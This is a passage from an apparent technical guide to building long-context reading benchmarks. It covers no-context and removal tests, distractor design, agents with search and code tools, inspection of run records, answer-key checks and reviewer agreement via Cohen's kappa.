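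MuSiQue tested its questions with models from 2020, so it only caught shortcuts that those models could use. A current model can probably name Namibia's second president from memory, so anyone who reuses these questions has to repeat the memory check.

### The no-context test

In the *no-context test*, the builder asks a model each question without the documents, to find items it can answer from memory or by guessing. The prompt and answer options should otherwise be the same as in the real test. The builder drops items that the model answers correctly too often.

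It is hard to decide how often a model must answer an item correctly before the item is dropped. With four options, a model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so the test will drop some sound items. It will also miss some items that the model can usually answer, because a model's answers vary between tries. If a model is right with probability *q* on each try, it is right at least twice in three tries with probability 3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³, and all three times with probability *q*³. The table uses *q* = 0.25 for sound items and *q* = 0.8 for items that the model usually answers correctly.

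| The builder drops an item if the model is right | Sound items dropped | Known items caught |
|---|---|---|
| On a single try | 25% | 80% |
| On at least two of three tries | 15.6% | 89.6% |
| On all three tries | 1.6% | 51.2% |

Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate items and the model already knows the answers to 300 of them. Dropping every item the model answers correctly in a single try leaves 585 items, of which 60 (10%) are known. Dropping only the items it answers correctly at least twice in three tries leaves 622, of which 31 (5%) are known. Dropping only those it answers correctly all three times leaves 835, but 146 of them (17%) are known. The two-out-of-three rule is the best of these, since it keeps more items than a single try and halves the share of known ones. Losing sound items does not bias the benchmark if the guesses are random, but at LongBench v2's price of about $27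 per question, dropping a quarter of 500 sound items wastes about $3,400.

These figures assume that the tries are independent, but repeated tries by one model are not. A model that is guessing may still pick the same option each time because it is the longest or sounds the most plausible. If a model always repeats its answer, three tries are no more informative than one, and every rule in the table drops 25% of sound items and catches 80% of known ones. Real models fall between independence and this extreme. Shuffling the options between tries stops a model from being right three times merely because it tends to pick option C. Using models from different developers also helps, although they were trained on much of the same text and tend to have learned the same facts.

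Asking for a free answer reduces lucky guesses further. At a guess rate of 5%, the two-of-three rule drops only 0.7% of sound items. But a test without the options can't reveal a giveaway in them, so multiple-choice items need testing both with and without the options. Leaving out the options doesn't reduce lucky guesses when few answers are possible. The annual-report question, which asks in which year one business unit first outsold another, has four possible answers whether or not the builder lists them.

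To reduce guessing, *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, tested three models from two developers on all 1,604 questions without the case files. The models were told to abstain unless they were confident. The researchers dropped the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. The three models score poorly without the files on the remaining 1,414 questions, but the researchers point out that this is because they used the same models to choose the questions. A fair estimate of how often models can answer the final questions without the files requires a model that took no part in the filtering.

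The average no-context score also gives a rough estimate of how many answers a model knows. If the score is *s* and the guess rate is *g*, the model knows about (*s* − *g*)/(1 − *g*) of the answers. GPT-4o scored 33.1% on LongBench v2 without the documents, so by this estimate it knew about 11% of the answers. The formula assumes that the model guesses blindly on the other questions, so "known" answers include any it can infer from the wording or the options.

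A question's own wording often gives the answer away, especially if a model wrote it. "In which year did the unit renamed in 2022 first outsell its rival, a year after the renaming?" can be answered "2023" without reading any annual reports. In *LongVidSearch*, Yu, Duan and Zhang (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 11,612 questions about long videos. GPT-5 then checked the questions and removed 33.7% of them because they contained their own answers.

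The no-context test can also remove more questions than any other filter, as it did for *XL-DocBench* (2026). This benchmark covers professional documents such as annual reports and clinical guidelines, with a median length of 211 pages. A model wrote 3,550 candidate questions. A judge model then received each question alone and rejected it if general knowledge, the document's metadata or the question's wording was enough to infer the answer. The researchers don't report how many questions this removed. Experts approved 2,104 questions, and the team then dropped those that were too easy, which left 1,519.

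### The removal test

The *removal test* deletes one piece of evidence and asks the question again. If the model still answers correctly, the question may require less reading than the builder thought.

Yu and colleagues applied the removal test to the LongVidSearch questions, which are supposed to require two, three or four separate video clips. They hid one clip at a time and asked GPT-5 to answer from the rest or say that the information was insufficient. They kept a question only if GPT-5 said the information was insufficient every time. The test rejected 46% of the 6,784 questions that had already passed a check of their logic. Ten reviewers later rejected 392 of 3,392 questions for remaining flaws, which could include being answerable from a single frame.

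A question can pass the removal test and still be easy. When the researchers gave models the right clips, every model they tried, including small ones such as Llama-3-8B, answered at least 96% of the questions correctly. The test shows that a question needs all its evidence, but it doesn't show that combining the evidence takes much reasoning.

A version that takes less compute checks whether any single document is enough to answer the question. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence used it to make training data for the open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Each question comes with 3 to 24 documents and is supposed to require combining several of them. The team asks the question again with each required document alone and rejects the question if any response matches the answer. The pipeline produced 47,653 examples that passed this check and later checks for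 correctness and clarity, and about 145,000 that failed.

The two methods catch different faults. Suppose a question is supposed to need documents A, B and C, but A and B are enough. The question passes the K2 check because no single document gives the answer. Removing C reveals the fault because the question can still be answered. The K2 check can also wrongly reject sound questions when answers are easy to guess, because it gives the model one chance per document. If the guess rate is *g* and there are *n* documents, the probability of a wrong rejection is 1 − (1 − *g*)^*n*. For the annual-report question, with four reports and four possible years, that is 68%. The check works much better for K2-Horizon's questions, which mostly ask for derived figures or lists that are hard to guess.

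How finely the builder divides the text also matters. In XL-DocBench, a judge model checked whether each candidate question was still answerable after one of the chosen chapters or sections was removed. Yet when experts marked the exact evidence, 416 of the 1,519 final questions (27%) needed only one page. The experts marked 2.3 pages per question on average, while the automatic pipeline had listed 9.1. XL-DocBench states that its chapter-level check cannot prove that an evidence set is minimal.

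#### Applying the test to the annual reports

The evidence for the annual-report question is four yearly sales tables and two notices, and the answer is 2023. The table shows what a model would probably answer after each removal of evidence, assuming the renamed unit stayed ahead in 2024.

| Removed passage | Likely answer | Is the passage necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 sales table | 2023 | Yes, because the unit might already have been ahead in 2021 |
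| 2022 sales table | 2023 | Yes, for the same reason |
| 2023 sales table | 2024 | Yes |
| 2024 sales table | 2023 | No |
| Notice of the renaming | Depends on the other units | Yes, unless the tables give the unit away |
| Notice of the resignation | Depends on the other units | Yes, unless the tables give the unit away |

The 2024 table is unnecessary because nothing in it can change the year in which the unit *first* came out ahead. Without it, the evidence is 1,600 tokens long, the scope falls from 1.67% to 1.33%, and the depth is still four. The last piece now ends at token 80,400, so the pieces span 60,400 tokens, and the dispersion falls from 0.75 to (60,400 − 1,600)/(120,000 − 1,600), or 0.50.

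The test is misleading for the 2021 and 2022 tables, because a model without them will probably still answer 2023 even though it can no longer rule out an earlier year. The same problem affects any passage that matters because it excludes an alternative. The builder can let the model reply that it cannot tell, as Yu and colleagues did, but some models will answer anyway. Editing the passage works better than deleting it. If the builder changes the 2021 figures so that the renamed unit was already ahead, the answer should become 2021, and a model that still answers 2023 has not used the table. No change to the 2024 figures can alter the answer, which confirms that the 2024 table is unnecessary. In a real document, the builder must also change any other passage that repeats the edited figures.

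Removing the notices can also show that a reader doesn't need them. If one name disappears from the 2022 table and one new name appears, a reader can tell without the notice which unit changed its name. If only one unit ever overtakes the unit whose head resigned, the tables alone are enough to answer the question.

The results are also confusing if the builder overlooked a summary of all four years' sales in the 2024 report, because removing any one of the original tables then has no effect. If the summary is 400 tokens long, it and the two notices total 800 tokens of evidence, a scope of 0.67%. The builder would discover the problem by testing on the full reports, but not by supplying the six listed passages and removing one, since the summary isn't among them.

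However, full-length tests of this one question take over two million input tokens for six removals with three tries each. The same 18 runs with only the listed evidence take about 30,000. A builder can run the short version first, then run the long version only on the questions that pass. Builders rarely need to remove passages in larger groups, because a model that can answer without three passages can normally answer when only one of them is missing.

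#### Turning the removed versions into questions

Removing a piece of evidence can also create a test item whose correct answer is that the documents don't contain the information. A second version of MuSiQue includes each question twice, once with all its evidence and once with a necessary fact missing. A model earns credit for its answer only if it correctly judges which of the two it can answer. The one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 on the ordinary test set to 2.3 on these pairs. The labels in this version were less reliable. One of the researchers checked 50 examples and disagreed with five labels.

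Without pairing, unanswerable questions can reward a model that too readily reports missing information. In XL-DocBench, 218 questions (14%) are unanswerable. GPT-5.2, given the documents as page images, answered 88.3% of these correctly but no more than 28.6% of any other type. The unanswerable questions accounted for more than half of its 22.9% overall score.

### Shared words, answer options and conspicuous text

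To test for word matching, a builder can run an ordinary word search with the question as the query, give the model only the top few passages, and see whether it answers correctly. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* found that word search retrieved most of the evidence needed for RULER-style questions. The paper tests each question under four conditions: no evidence, the full input, the retrieved passages, and the evidence alone. Comparing a model's answers to the same question across these conditions shows whether it relied on memory, and whether a wrong answer came from failing to find the evidence or failing to use it.

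The *Marigold* question about the harbor papers resists keyword search fairly well. A search for "north warehouse", "*Marigold*" and "docked" finds the harbor master's letter and the staff notices, but it misses the minutes that date the regatta because the question never mentions a regatta. A builder can make the annual-report question more resistant by rewording the notice to "From 1 March, Coastal Services will trade as Harbor Solutions", which shares almost no words with "the unit renamed in 2022".

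NoLiMa applies this idea to the needle test, as in the question that links the Semper Opera House to Dresden. *HeadMem* uses 58 needle-question pairs, each at five depths, for 290 questions per input length. Small open models do badly on NoLiMa. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%.

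Both models were already wrong most of the time at 4,000 tokens, so length is only part of the difficulty. A model may also fail because it doesn't know where the opera house is. A builder who rewords questions in this way should also ask about the connection separately, without the long text. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a second needle that states the connection. In some versions that needle contradicts what the model learned in training. It might place the opera house in Hamburg, so that a model relying on memory gives the wrong answer. Models must also cite the needles they used, which makes lucky answers easier to spot.

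Answer options need their own test. The builder gives the model only the four options and asks which is most likely to be correct. On 400 items, blind guessing gives 25%, with a margin of error of about four points, so a score of 30% or more means that something in the options gives answers away. Common causes are a correct option that is longer or more precise than the others, or the only one of the right type. *REALHOP* (2026) takes its wrong options from the endpoints of three competing chains planned in advance. For the *Marigold* question, they could be the people who ran the north warehouse when three other ships docked. Each option is then a plausible name and the right answer to a similar question.

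*LongSocialBench* (2026), a benchmark about online discussion threads, compared multiple-choice questions with the same questions without the options. The 18 models scored 7.6 points lower on average without them, but their ranking was the same. Blind guessing alone would produce a gap of that size if models worked out about 70% of the answers, so the gap isn't necessarily a sign of bad options. The benchmark also tested the questions with parts of the input missing and with the comments shuffled. Shuffling is a good check for questions meant to depend on the order of events, since a model that still answers correctly has not used the order.

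Evidence can also stand out from the text around it. Karpinska and colleagues criticize the needle test partly because a needle unrelated to its surroundings is easier to find. Benchmark builders can check for this by giving a model the documents *without* the question and asking which passages are the evidence. Trivedi and colleagues trained a model to do this while building MuSiQue. Its F1 score for identifying the evidence paragraphs was 92.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA (another collection of multi-hop questions), 67.6 on HotpotQA, and 0.0 on MuSiQue. When the researchers gave MuSiQue distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, the score rose to 66.4. The model had learned to recognize the kind of paragraph that people write questions about.

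### Repairing questions with distractors

Some failed questions are worth repairing. In Min and colleagues' study, the 35 questions with weak distractors might have worked with better distractors, while the 26 with superfluous clues needed rewriting. A useful distractor makes the shortcut produce a wrong answer without changing the correct one.

Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, found shortcuts in 26 of 50 HotpotQA questions and wrote a program that makes distractor paragraphs to block them. One question asks what title Kasper Schmeichel's father won in a 1992 vote by the IFFHS, an organization that compiles football statistics. The answer is "World's Best Goalkeeper". No other paragraph mentions such a vote, so a model can answer without knowing who the father is. The program copies the paragraph with the answer and changes "Goalkeeper" to "Defender". It also replaces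 the father's name with an unrelated one, because otherwise the question would have two correct answers. A model that only looks for the vote now finds two titles and has to identify Schmeichel's father to choose between them.

The program took its replacement names from other articles, so a model could have learned to ignore any paragraph with a name found nowhere else in the input. Jiang and Bansal therefore added the real article for each replacement name. They had no evidence that their models used this clue, but they wanted to keep later models from using it.

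The same approach works for the annual reports. If only one unit overtakes the unit whose head resigned, the builder can change the sales figures so that other units overtake it in 2022 and 2024. A model that skipped the renaming notice may then answer with one of those wrong years. To keep the tables from revealing which unit was renamed, the builder can have the firm close one unit and open another in 2022, so that two names disappear from the table and two new ones appear.

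Distractors close to a question in meaning lower scores more than those that only share its words. Li, Fu and colleagues found this in *Haystack Engineering* using HaystackCraft, a benchmark they built from multi-hop questions and the links between English Wikipedia articles. They filled the input with the articles that several kinds of search system ranked highest for each question, and tested ten models. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that distractors from a search system lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap grew as distractors were added. HotpotQA's builders chose distractors by shared words, which may be one reason so many of them were weak.

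#### Can models learn to spot the distractors?

The main objection to this repair is that models can also learn to recognize the new distractors. Min and colleagues replaced HotpotQA's distractors with the paragraphs that most confused their one-paragraph model. They also tried choosing only from paragraphs about the same type of thing as the evidence, such as a person. Both changes sharply lowered the model's score, but the score mostly recovered after the model trained on questions with the new distractors. Jiang and Bansal saw a smaller recovery in a model designed for one-step questions.

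| Experiment | Original distractors | New distractors | New distractors, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues, most confusing paragraphs (F1) | 67.1 | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Min and colleagues, same type of subject (F1) | 67.1 | 40.7 | 58.4 |
| Jiang and Bansal, altered copies (exact match) | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |

Some of the recovery is not evidence that the models learned to spot distractors. Of the 100 questions Min and colleagues sorted, 34 needed only one passage regardless of the distractors, so a retrained model can still get those right.

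The objection matters because developers train models on data that resembles benchmark questions. The K2 Team, for example, modeled its multi-document training questions on the AA-LCR benchmark. A model trained on thousands of such questions may learn patterns in how builders choose evidence and distractors, even if it has never seen the benchmark's own questions.

The best protection is to make each distractor evidence for some other question, as MuSiQue does. The builder can write one question about Harbor Solutions and another about a different renamed unit, using the same annual reports for both. Each notice is then evidence for one question and a distractor for the other, so a model cannot tell which it is without reading the question. This doesn't help with questions a model can answer from memory, so the builder still has to repeat the no-context test when new models come out.

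## Allowing or forbidding search and code

The shortcut tests assume that a model receives the whole input at once. But people increasingly use models as agents, which work in steps and can search files or run programs. An agent's score depends on the model, its tools and the software that connects them, known as a *harness*. A builder has to decide whether to measure that whole system or only how well the model reads.

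### A task that two lines of code solve

Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, generated documents that put five people in five rooms and then list up to 1,000 changes, such as "Ann and Ben swapped rooms". The model must say where everyone ends up. If `room` holds the starting positions, two lines of Python give the answer:

```
for a, b in re.findall(r"(\w+) and (\w+) swapped rooms", text):
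    room[a], room[b] = room[b], room[a]
```

The first line finds each pair of names, and the second swaps their rooms. A program like this solved all 15 of Lee's documents, and it would work just as well on 64,000 swaps. A model that can run code needs to read only the question, the starting positions and enough of the list to learn its format.

Lee also asked ten models to solve the task without code or tools. On the five documents with 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were right every time, and four models were never right. Sonnet typically wrote almost 28,000 tokens of reasoning per document.

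In another test, Lee split each document into chunks of 50 lines, asked the model only for the pairs of names in each chunk, and had a program apply the swaps in order. GPT-6.1 Terra went from solving none of the five longest documents to solving all five, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, also solved them all. The program did all the tracking, so these scores show only that the models can read a single line correctly. The near-zero scores of leading models on the hardest problems in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* are evidence about the models' own tracking only if the models couldn't run code.

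### Reading long inputs in short pieces

Search and code also help with questions about real documents. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, saved each long input as text files and gave the model a command line with standard search tools. The model searches for a name or phrase, reads a short passage around each match, and searches again. When its context reaches 12,000 tokens, it performs a step called compaction, in which it writes a brief of what it has found and what it plans to do next, then continues in a fresh context with only the task and the brief. The context never exceeds 16,000 tokens.

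The researchers compared these agents with the same models reading the full input. The table shows scores on five of their seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.5, full input | Claude Opus 4.5, searching | GPT-5.6 Sol, full input | GPT-5.6 Sol, searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | 68.0 | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.6 |
| AA-LCR | 65.0 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 83.0 |
| Loong | 70.1 | 79.3 | 79.3 | 82.7 |
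| RULER | 62.5 | 95.7 | 65.5 | 96.4 |
| BABILong | 67.1 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 94.0 |

AA-LCR's questions require reasoning across several documents. GPT-5.6 Sol did no worse on them when it searched than when it received the full text, and it read about 11,000 new tokens per question instead of 94,000.

The gains from searching are probably smaller than the table suggests. The RULER inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, too long for Claude Opus 4.5's 200,000-token window. GPT-5.6 Sol's window is large enough, but it scored 65.5% with the full input, far below the 95.4% that Sandlund measured for the older GPT-5.4 at 320,000 tokens. The agents also wrote much more. On Loong, Claude Opus 4.5 produced about 190 tokens per question with the full input and about 4,200 when searching, so some of its gain may come from extra reasoning. On LongBench v2, the models seem to have read selectively even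 in the "full input" runs, since Claude Opus 4.5 took in about 35,000 new tokens per question, roughly half the length of the median document.

Belcak and colleagues conclude that these tasks don't need long contexts, but accept that other tasks might. None of their seven benchmarks resembles Oolong, where almost every line is evidence for the answer.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) reports tests on Oolong. The input is stored as a variable in a Python session, and the main model at first sees only facts such as the input's length and opening words. The model writes code to inspect parts of the text. That code can also call a language model on any slice, for example in a loop that classifies 100 lines at a time, and save the results for the next step. The main model was GPT-5, and the sub-calls used the cheaper GPT-5-mini.

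| Setup | Oolong | Oolong-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reads the full input | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no sub-calls | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Code and sub-calls | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Code and up to three levels of sub-calls | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The Oolong inputs had 131,000 tokens. Oolong-Pairs, made for the study, has shorter inputs of 32,000 tokens but asks for every pair of entries that meets some condition. Sub-calls clearly helped, but the exact gains are uncertain because there were only 50 questions for Oolong and 20 for Oolong-Pairs. Some of the improvement on Oolong-Pairs also comes from writing out the answer, because a program can print a long list of pairs more easily than a model can write one. The average cost of an Oolong question rose from $0.14 to $0.43.

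*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduces the method with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant sub-calls, badly formatted answers and a sharp rise in token use.

#### When the full input works better

Some systems that shorten the input make results worse. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses generated logs of an agent playing a guessing game. The agent tries to identify a hidden item, such as a Pokémon, and after each wrong guess learns which attributes of its guess match the hidden item. The logs are 32,000 to four million tokens long, and the questions include which item fits all the feedback so far. One version replaces all names with codes so that knowledge of Pokémon doesn't help.

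Fang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, an open model, either the full log or one of four add-ons that select or summarize parts of it. The model did better with the full log at most lengths. The researchers think this is because each piece of feedback rules out some candidates, so a search or summary that misses one piece can lead to a wrong answer. But none of these add-ons works like an agent that chooses its own searches and runs code, so the result is weak evidence against tools in general.

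Fang and colleagues also measured how many tokens a model must go through to collect the evidence for each question, which can help a builder predict when searching will work. In logs of 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 68.2% on the group of questions that needed about 540 tokens on average and 25.3% on the group that needed about 11,400. An agent that reads a few short passages can easily cover 540 tokens, but it may miss something in 11,400.

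### Forbidding tools

The simplest option is to give the model the full input and no tools. Every model then works under the same conditions, and the score reflects its own reading and state tracking. Researchers comparing model designs need this, which is why LEAPS told models not to rely on code. The builder should also make tools unavailable, because a model may ignore the instruction.

Forbidding search and code limits the input to what fits in the model's context window. It also makes the output limit more important, since the model has to write out work that a program would otherwise do. In Lee's test, Nemotron-3-Ultra, a large open model, reached its 32,768-token output limit on every document with 1,000 swaps without giving an answer. The builder still has to run the shortcut tests.

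### Allowing tools and inspecting the record

If the builder allows tools, the harness can save every command the model runs. The builder can then see which files the model opened and what it calculated, which the answer alone doesn't show. In the harbor example, if a model correctly names Ferris as head of the north warehouse without opening the committee minutes, it either found the regatta's date elsewhere or took a shortcut.

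In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) inspected such records on a large scale. Their benchmark has 362 questions about 9,664 workplace documents in eight fields, such as law and finance. Even the smallest of the eight collections has 22 million tokens, so no model can read a whole collection. The agent gets a command line, the documents for one field and no internet access, and must work out a single number. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.7%.

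To make searching harder, the researchers used descriptions in the questions instead of words that led to the evidence within one or two searches. They then manually inspected all 413 correct runs by the two best models and found no case where a model read the answer from a file or got it without the intended reasoning.

- *Leaked answers:* No correct run opened a file with the answers, the grading data or other models' results. A few runs searched the whole computer, but all of those ended in wrong answers.
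- *Effort:* GPT-5.5 used a median of 12 commands in its correct runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 34. Only two of the 413 runs took five commands or fewer.
- *Method:* On one question, which only GPT-5.5 got right, the model wrote a program to read the tables, dropped incomplete years and calculated a growth rate of 51%. Other models matched text and used the wrong part of the table, or answered 151% because they forgot to subtract the starting value.

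If the inspectors would have recognized every shortcut, finding none in 413 runs means that the true rate is probably below 1%. But they could have missed subtle shortcuts. A record shows which commands a model ran, but not whether it already knew a figure or guessed between two candidates. Running many commands doesn't prove that a model reasoned well, since an agent can search at length and then guess. Guo and colleagues also argue that a general shortcut is unlikely because there were 56 questions that no model solved. That is good evidence against a trick that works on every question, but individual questions could still have separate flaws.

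The benchmark's own team did the inspection, which covered only two of the eight models. A stronger audit would have outsiders check a sample of the runs and count how many correct runs opened every document the question was meant to require. The builder could then apply the removal test to the documents that correct runs skipped.

### Writing questions that need judgement on every line

A builder can also allow tools but write questions that a simple program can't answer. If every staff notice in the harbor papers used the form "Ferris replaces Dunn from 10 June", a program could list everyone who ever ran the north warehouse. But it would miss a letter that says "Dunn's back is no better, so Ferris will keep the keys until further notice". Oolong resists simple programs because it hides the category of each text. In the recursive language model tests, GPT-5 did worse on Oolong with code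 alone than by reading the text directly. Zhang and colleagues found that another model, Qwen3-Coder, had to fall back on keywords when it couldn't make sub-calls.

A harness can still handle questions like these by sending each line to a model. GPT-5 scored higher with sub-calls than without them, so the score doesn't measure how much one model can keep track of at once. But some model has to read and judge the lines, which may be all the builder wants to ensure.

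Free text makes each line harder to interpret, which can hide the effect of length. In a separate test on 500 comments from software issue trackers, a small model that Lee adapted for the task identified the recorded value 68.8% of the time, compared with 61.0% for a baseline that used only how common each value was. To check whether a question needs judgement, a builder can ask a coding agent to write the best program it can that doesn't call a model, and publish that program's score next to the score of a naive guess.

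### Should the score describe the model or the system?

People who favor system scores point out that users care whether they get the right answer, not whether the model read every page. Reading everything is also expensive. Based on three open models, Belcak and colleagues estimate that generating a token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a context window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Some benchmarks are therefore designed to test agents. *LOCA-bench* (2026), for example, keeps the task the same and enlarges the environment the agent has to explore, such as by adding courses to a simulated teaching platform.

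The main argument for scoring the model alone is that a system's score can change a lot even when the model stays the same. On 104 AGORA questions, GPT-5.5 scored 54.8% with a bare command line and 68.3% in OpenHands, a fuller harness. That difference is almost three times the gap between the two best models on the whole benchmark. In Gu, Zhang and colleagues' *PEEK* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 35.1 on one part of Oolong as a recursive language model, and 78.2 with a map of the input added to its prompt. The map holds up to 1,024 tokens of notes from earlier questions about the same text. Those notes can include earlier results, so the second score partly measures what the system has already worked out.

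Allowing search can also change which model scores higher. On AA-LCR, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 4.5 by 17 points when both had the full input, but Claude was one point ahead when both searched. A company choosing a model to search its archive should use the scores with search, and would learn more by testing the harness it plans to use. The full-input scores are the ones to use when choosing a model to follow a long conversation without tools.

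If the inputs fit in the context window, a builder can publish scores with and without tools for the same questions, using the same output limit for both and reporting the harness's name and version. The difference between the scores shows how much the tools contribute. For longer inputs, only the score with tools is possible, and the builder should publish the run records with it.

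## Checking that questions have one right answer

A benchmark that resists every shortcut can still mark a correct response wrong if its answer key has errors or a question has more than one defensible answer. If 8% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that reads perfectly scores about 92%. To find these faults, a builder can ask each question with only the evidence supplied, have someone else solve it, search the documents for other defensible answers, and compare the grader's marks with a person's.

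### Answering from the evidence alone

In the *evidence-only test*, a model or a person answers the question using only the evidence from the input. An answer that matches the key suggests that the listed passages are enough to reach it. The annual-report question, about when one business unit first outsold another, has 2,000 tokens of evidence in a 120,000-token input, so the builder can easily run the test several times with several models. Yang and colleagues similarly confirmed that models could solve LongBioBench's tasks in short inputs.

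The result is more informative next to the same model's result on the full input.

| Evidence only | Full input | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The evidence is enough, and the model can find it or has a shortcut |
| Right | Wrong | The model lost the evidence in the long input, or the input contains a passage that contradicts the key |
| Wrong | Right | The evidence list is incomplete, or the model has a shortcut |
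| Wrong | Wrong | The key is wrong, the evidence list is incomplete, or the reasoning is too hard for the model |

A builder should have a person read the questions that models fail on this test, rather than drop them automatically as LURCH and WildTrace did. This takes only minutes per item because the evidence is short.

In *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, Do, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested models on OfficeQA, a benchmark about historical US Treasury bulletins, and gave them only the relevant pages. The best score was 57%. The models didn't have to search a long input, so the errors must have had other causes. They could have come from hard calculations, badly converted pages or wrong answer keys, and the score doesn't show which.

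A question can pass this check and still have more than one right answer. The person who wrote the answer key usually also listed the evidence, so the list leaves out any passage that person overlooked.

### Having somebody else solve the question

Next, a second person solves the question from the full documents without seeing the answer key. Someone who sees the key first tends to stop after finding support for it. The second solver also needs more time than LongBench v2's reviewers, who could give up after 15 minutes.

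If the answer comes from a table, a program can solve the question the second time. To build π²-Bench, Do and colleagues took tables from Wikipedia and had a model write a question about each one, along with a database query that answers it. The same model then wrote a separate Python program to answer the question from the same table. They kept a question only if the query and the program gave the same answer.

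The researchers then reviewed 250 of the surviving questions, chosen from those with high complexity ratings. They left 209 unchanged, corrected the question or the answer in 19, and dropped 22 that would have needed rebuilding. So 41 of the 250, or 16%, had a fault even though the two programs agreed. They put 50 of the remaining 228 questions into a development set and 178 into the test set.

Comparing the two programs' answers missed these faults partly because the programs were not very independent. One model wrote both from the same table and question wording, so a wrong table entry or a vague question would affect both in the same way. The programs also never read the long input given to the tested models, which includes pages from a web search. If one of those pages gives an older figure, the question may have a second answer that neither program could find.

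*HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made the two solutions more independent by using models from different developers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translate a finished puzzle into formal rules, and a solver program works out the answers from each translation. The researchers release a puzzle only if the two reviewed translations give the same answers. The benchmark's Chinese logic puzzles are short by long-context standards, with backgrounds averaging 3,300 characters in one set and 8,700 in the other.

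Both translations may contain the same misreading, so a logic expert reviews every puzzle, including those on which the translations agree. Two automatic checks help the expert. One looks for a situation that the formal rules allow but the puzzle's text forbids, which means a rule is missing. The other removes one rule at a time and examines the situations that this newly allows. If the text permits one of them, the rule was too strict. The expert corrects faulty translations and clarifies or excludes ambiguous puzzles.

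This much care is worthwhile because formal translations are often wrong. *HyperLogic* cites an audit that found errors in 42.5% of the translations in FOLIO, an older collection of logic problems. Correcting the labels changed models' scores by 11 to 23 points.

A builder can use the same method on the annual reports without any formal logic. Two people each write the question as a spreadsheet formula and note the page each number came from. If they took the 2022 sales from different pages, the builder has found a possible ambiguity before testing any model on the question.

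#### Measuring how well two reviewers agree

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 items for faults. Both pass 90, both flag 4, and they disagree on 6. Their 94% agreement doesn't show that they can recognize a fault, because two people who pass almost everything will agree most of the time anyway.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

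kappa = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If the six disagreements split evenly, each reviewer passes 93 items and flags 7. By chance, both would pass an item with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.865 and both would flag it with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.005, so the chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is 0.87. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.54.

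Kappa depends heavily on how common faults are. In all three cases below, the reviewers agree on 94% of the items.

| Both pass | Both flag | Disagree | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | 6 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 4 | 6 | 0.54 |
| 94 | 0 | 6 | −0.03 |

In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts checked 85 exam questions for flaws. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. For several rare or subjective flaws, kappa was low or even negative although the experts agreed on a moderate to high percentage of questions. It was 0.75 for negatively worded questions, which are easy to recognize, and 0.24 for answer options that were too long or complex. Benchmark reviewers will therefore probably agree more if they answer specific questions, such as "Does any later document change a figure used in the answer?",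 than if they judge whether an item is good.

A good benchmark has few faults, so its kappa will often look mediocre, and a builder should publish the four counts beside it. The counts also help to estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. In the example, one reviewer caught 4 of the 7 items that the other flagged, or 57%. If the reviewers work independently and all their flags are right, each finds about 57% of the faulty items, so there are about 7 / 0.57 = 12 in total. The reviewers found 10 between them, so they missed about two. They probably missed more than that, because two people tend to miss the same subtle faults.

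### Searching for a second defensible answer

Two careful solvers can agree on an answer and both overlook a passage that supports a different one. In the annual-report question, suppose Harbor Solutions is the unit renamed in 2022, Inland Freight is the unit whose head resigned in 2023, and the sales figures, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

| Year | Harbor Solutions | Inland Freight |
|---|---|---|
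| 2021 | 31 | 44 |
| 2022, in the 2022 report | 39 | 42 |
| 2022, as restated in the 2023 report | 41 | 40 |
| 2023 | 48 | 45 |

In 2023 the firm moved a $2 million contract from one unit's accounts to the other's, and a note near the end of the 2023 report restates the 2022 sales to match. Harbor Solutions first came out ahead in 2023 by the original figures, but in 2022 by the restated ones. The evidence-only test would not reveal this conflict, because the note isn't on the evidence list.

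The question has to specify which figures count. If it includes "using the sales that each report gives for its own year", the answer is 2023. If it includes "using the most recent figures given for each year", the answer is 2022, and the question is harder because the reader has to check later reports for restatements. With this wording, the 2024 report matters because it might restate the 2022 sales again, though its sales table was unnecessary in the removal test. The builder would have to update the evidence list, the scope and the dispersion.

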